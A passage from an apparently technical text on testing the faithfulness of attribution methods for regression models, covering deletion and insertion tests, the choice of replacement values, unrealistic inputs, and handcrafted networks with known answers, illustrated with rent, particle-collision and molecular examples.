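A second test replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers. If the explanation depends on what the network learned, it should then change. Lucatelli and colleagues compared the trained network with five random versions and found that the random networks' scores resembled each other more than they resembled the trained network's. This test works equally well for regression and classification, and it can detect a method whose scores mostly reflect the input or the architecture. But a method could pass it even if every score had the wrong sign.

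### Deleting features when the output is a number

Deletion tests replace the features of an input one by one, starting with the highest relevance score, and record the model's output after each step. For an image classifier, the output for "cat" should fall quickly if the pixels with the highest relevance are the ones that matter. Insertion tests start from an empty or blurred image and add the real pixels in the same order. One can also count how often a classifier's predicted class changes, as *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) does for language models, but this count can't be used for regression models because they don't predict classes.

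A regression output can also move in either direction. Suppose the rent model includes street noise, and noise lowers the rent of our flat by 70 euros compared with a typical flat. The model then predicts 730 euros for this flat and 640 for the typical one. Two explanations divide the difference of 90 euros:

| Feature | Change in rent when we insert the typical value | Explanation A | Explanation B |
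|---|---|---|---|
| Area | −100 | 100 | 50 |
| Distance | −60 | 60 | 45 |
| Noise | +70 | −70 | −5 |
| Sum | −90 | 90 | 90 |

Replacing the features from the highest score to the lowest gives rents of 730, 630, 570 and 640 euros. The curve falls below its endpoint and then rises, so it makes little sense to measure its height above zero. Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, instead measure its distance from a straight line between the two endpoints. With $x^{(j)}$ for the input after $j$ replacements and $\ell_j$ for the height of the line, the deletion area is

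$$\sum_{j=0}^{n} \bigl[\ell_j - f(x^{(j)})\bigr]$$

The line here has the values 730, 700, 670 and 640, so the area is 70 + 100 = 170 euros. Ordering the features by the absolute size of their scores in explanation A would put noise second and reduce the area to 40 euros. If the features don't interact, a random order gives an area of zero on average.

The scores in explanations A and B have the same order, so both explanations get 170 euros. They also have the same sum, so a conservation check can't distinguish them either. To find the fault in B, we have to compare the size of each score with that of the actual change. A's scores match the changes exactly, while B's are off by 50, 15 and 65 euros.

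This comparison is harder when features interact. In the auction with bids of 1,100 and 900, removing bidder A lowers the price by 200 and removing bidder B changes nothing, but their Shapley values are 650 and 450. The Shapley values differ from these changes because they also average over situations in which the other bidder is absent, so the mismatch doesn't make them wrong. A fair test of sizes has to use the same comparison as the explanation.

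Interactions can mislead even a test that uses only the order of the features. Hama and colleagues construct an example with three features that, added on their own, raise the output by 3, 2 and 1. The first two overlap. If adding both raises the output by 3.5 instead of 5, the Shapley values are 2.25, 1.25 and 1. An insertion test in that order gives outputs of 3, 3.5 and 4.5. Adding the third feature before the second gives 3, 4 and 4.5, which rises faster, so a method that calculates Shapley values perfectly would score worse than one that swaps the last two features. Hama and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the model is a sum of separate feature effects, or an increasing function of such a sum.

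Many studies compare their explanations only with a random order. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) reports that Shapley-based scores beat random order in both deletion and insertion tests across 30 sales series. This result is useful, but beating random order is a weak test that explanation B would also pass.

Lucatelli and colleagues used a stricter control, removing inputs in an order based on their size. They also never removed the target's own most recent value, because the network copies it directly to the output and any method that ranked it first would look faithful. Integrated gradients identified influential inputs better than either control did. But Lucatelli and colleagues measured the absolute change in the prediction, which can shrink when opposing effects cancel. In the flat example, removing area changes the rent by 100 euros, but removing noise as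 well reduces the total change to 30 euros, even though these are the two largest effects.

### The replacement value can decide the winner

A deletion test must replace the deleted feature with something. Picard and colleagues show that this choice determines which attribution method is best even for a linear model, where all the effects are known. If the test replaces features with zero, the best deletion order depends on each weight times its feature's value, which is the order that gradient × input and integrated gradients give. If the test instead adds random noise to the features, the best order depends on the weights alone, which is the order that sensitivity analysis gives.

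For example, suppose a flat has 60 square metres at 10 euros each and 2 balconies at 50 euros each. Setting the area to zero lowers the rent by 600 euros, and setting the balconies to zero lowers it by 100. Adding noise between 0 and 1 changes the rent by an average of 5 euros for the area and 25 for the balconies. The larger effect has switched from the area to the balconies, although the model and the flat are the same. (This noise raises the rent on average, so a test that rewards a low output would have to start with the smallest weight. The proof by Picard and colleagues has this order reversed, but the order still depends only on the weights.)

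They found the same instability in image classifiers. The deletion test's ranking of more than 15 attribution methods changed with the replacement used. The insertion test's ranking was more stable for one of their two networks, but about 80 per cent of the insertion score came from images unlike the training data. None of the existing replacements both removed the information and kept the images realistic.

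Picard and colleagues propose a replacement image that sets all activations in the network's last hidden layer to zero. This makes sense for a classifier, but a regression network would then output its last layer's bias, a reference value that nobody chose.

Hama and colleagues tested regression directly, with a network that predicts the combined mass of two colliding electrons from 16 measurements. For each collision, they took the replacement values from a similar collision with a very different predicted mass, from a random collision, or from the average of all collisions. The insertion areas in gigaelectronvolts (GeV, the unit of mass in particle physics) were as follows, where higher is better:

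| Method | Similar collision | Random collision | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP (Shapley values) | 18.5 | 30.4 | 23.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 18.3 | 28.4 | 21.5 |
| LIME (a local linear model) | 17.3 | 27.0 | 11.9 |
| Gradient × input | 7.6 | 14.7 | 21.6 |
| Random order | −0.4 | 3.8 | 4.2 |

Gradient × input performed far worse than integrated gradients in the first two tests but matched it in the third, probably because gradient × input has an implicit baseline of zero. Hama and colleagues had standardised the inputs, so zero was the average, and the third test also used the average as its baseline. A deletion or insertion test therefore partly measures whether the test and the explanation use the same baseline.

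### Inputs that cannot exist

Replacing features one at a time can create inputs unlike anything in the training data, which *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) calls the main drawback of common faithfulness tests. If the output changes, the replaced feature may have been important, or the network may have responded badly to an unfamiliar input.

The collision data have this problem because only 8 of the 16 measurements are independent, and physicists calculate the other 8 from them. Replacing one component of an electron's momentum but not its total energy therefore produces inputs that describe an impossible electron. With replacement values from a random collision, one insertion area, which is a sum over all the steps and not a predicted mass, exceeded 150 GeV. Hama and colleagues traced this large value to an extreme model output for artificial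 inputs partway through the test.

One way to avoid strange inputs is to remove the highest-ranked features from the training data and train a new network, which should be much less accurate if those features were important. Hama and colleagues tried this with the collision data and with house prices from Bangalore. To their surprise, the error grew almost linearly as they removed more features, so the highest-ranked features seemed no more important than the rest. Ranking by signed scores, a control they expected to do worse, worked almost as well as ranking by absolute size.

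The test can't show whether the attribution methods failed or the new networks recovered the missing information from related features. It also shows which features a new network needs for accurate predictions, while an attribution should show which features the original network used.

Both problems are worse for molecules. Removing a hydrogen atom from water leaves OH, a fragment for which a network trained on QM9 could predict almost anything. If the predicted energy fell by 8 eV, this would not show that a score of 5 eV for the hydrogen atom misrepresents the network's calculation for water. The hydrogen atom also can't be replaced with an average atom, because no such atom exists.

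Moving an atom changes many distances at once, so it can't test the score of a single pair either. A chemist could instead replace one group with another, such as a hydrogen atom with fluorine, and let the new molecule relax so that both molecules resemble the training data. The chemist would estimate beforehand how much of the predicted change should appear near the new atom. But the rest of the molecule also adjusts, so some of the change may correctly appear elsewhere.

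Another test leaves the atoms in place and blocks the messages between two of them inside the network. In the earlier network with one oxygen and one hydrogen atom, blocking these messages lowers the predicted energy from 11.25 to 5 eV. This decrease of 6.25 eV equals the pair's GNN-LRP score. The match would be less exact in a real network, which is nonlinear and was not trained with blocked messages, but the test still compares the size of a score with the size of its effect.

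### Models with known answers

None of these tests has a correct set of scores to compare against. The comparisons with Shapley values on five datasets used another explanation as the standard, and the references in the Lorenz-63 study described the physical system rather than the network. Failed simulations can show that a potential is unreliable, but they cannot show that its explanation is unfaithful.

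If researchers build a network by hand, they know how it computes its output. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, provide a collection of such networks, each with one simple behaviour, and several of them output a continuous number. The table shows the mean squared error of four attribution methods against the expected scores:

| Behaviour of the network | Integrated gradients | Shapley values, sampled | Kernel SHAP | Gradient × input |
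|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds up weighted features | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One feature cancels another | 0.175 | 0.055 | 0.470 | 0.175 |
| One feature changes another's weight | 0 | 0.073 | 0.128 | 0 |
| A value of zero affects the output | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11.9 |

All four methods handle the weighted sum, but no method is best in every row. The large error in the last row confirms the weakness of gradient × input described earlier, that a feature with a value of zero always gets a score of zero. The methods in the second and third columns both estimate Shapley values, so the gap between their results probably comes largely from the estimation.

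The "known" answers also depend on a convention. Lee and colleagues derived them by setting features to a baseline, usually zero. When one feature changes another's weight, someone has to choose how to divide their joint effect between them, as when dividing the cost of a purchase between quantity and price. The Shapley value may have a nonzero error in the third row because it divides this effect differently, not because it is wrong about the network. The answer for a weighted sum is much less controversial once the baseline is fixed.

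The tests are good at finding programming errors. DeepLIFT, another attribution method, had an error of 62.9 on one network where it should have had none. Lee and colleagues traced this to a normalisation step that a popular software library applied in the wrong place, and correcting the placement reduced the error to zero.

Results from handcrafted networks may not carry over to trained ones. When one feature cancelled another, the error of integrated gradients was 0.175 on the handcrafted network but 0.060 on a trained one. Lee and colleagues suggest that the trained network spread the cancellation over many neurons, which left fewer slopes at zero. However, the correct explanation is less certain for a trained network, because the network only approximates the intended function.

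This matters for anyone who builds a similar test for molecules. The obvious target is a sum over atoms, for example 6 eV for every carbon and 3 eV for every hydrogen. As in the earlier hydrocarbon example, a trained network might fit the same totals with 8 eV per carbon and 2 eV per hydrogen. The test would then mark a faithful explanation as wrong, because it would report 8 and 2 instead of 6 and 3.

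Setting the weights by hand avoids this. If SchNet's interaction blocks add nothing to the atoms' lists, each atom's energy depends only on its element. A faithful explanation relative to zero must then give every atom its own energy and every bond zero. This test would catch a method that assigns energy to bonds because that looks plausible, but it is an easy case because no information passes between atoms. The oxygen–hydrogen network is a harder case because, although the pair's 6.25 eV is clearly the effect of the messages, a test of per-atom scores would again need a rule for dividing it.
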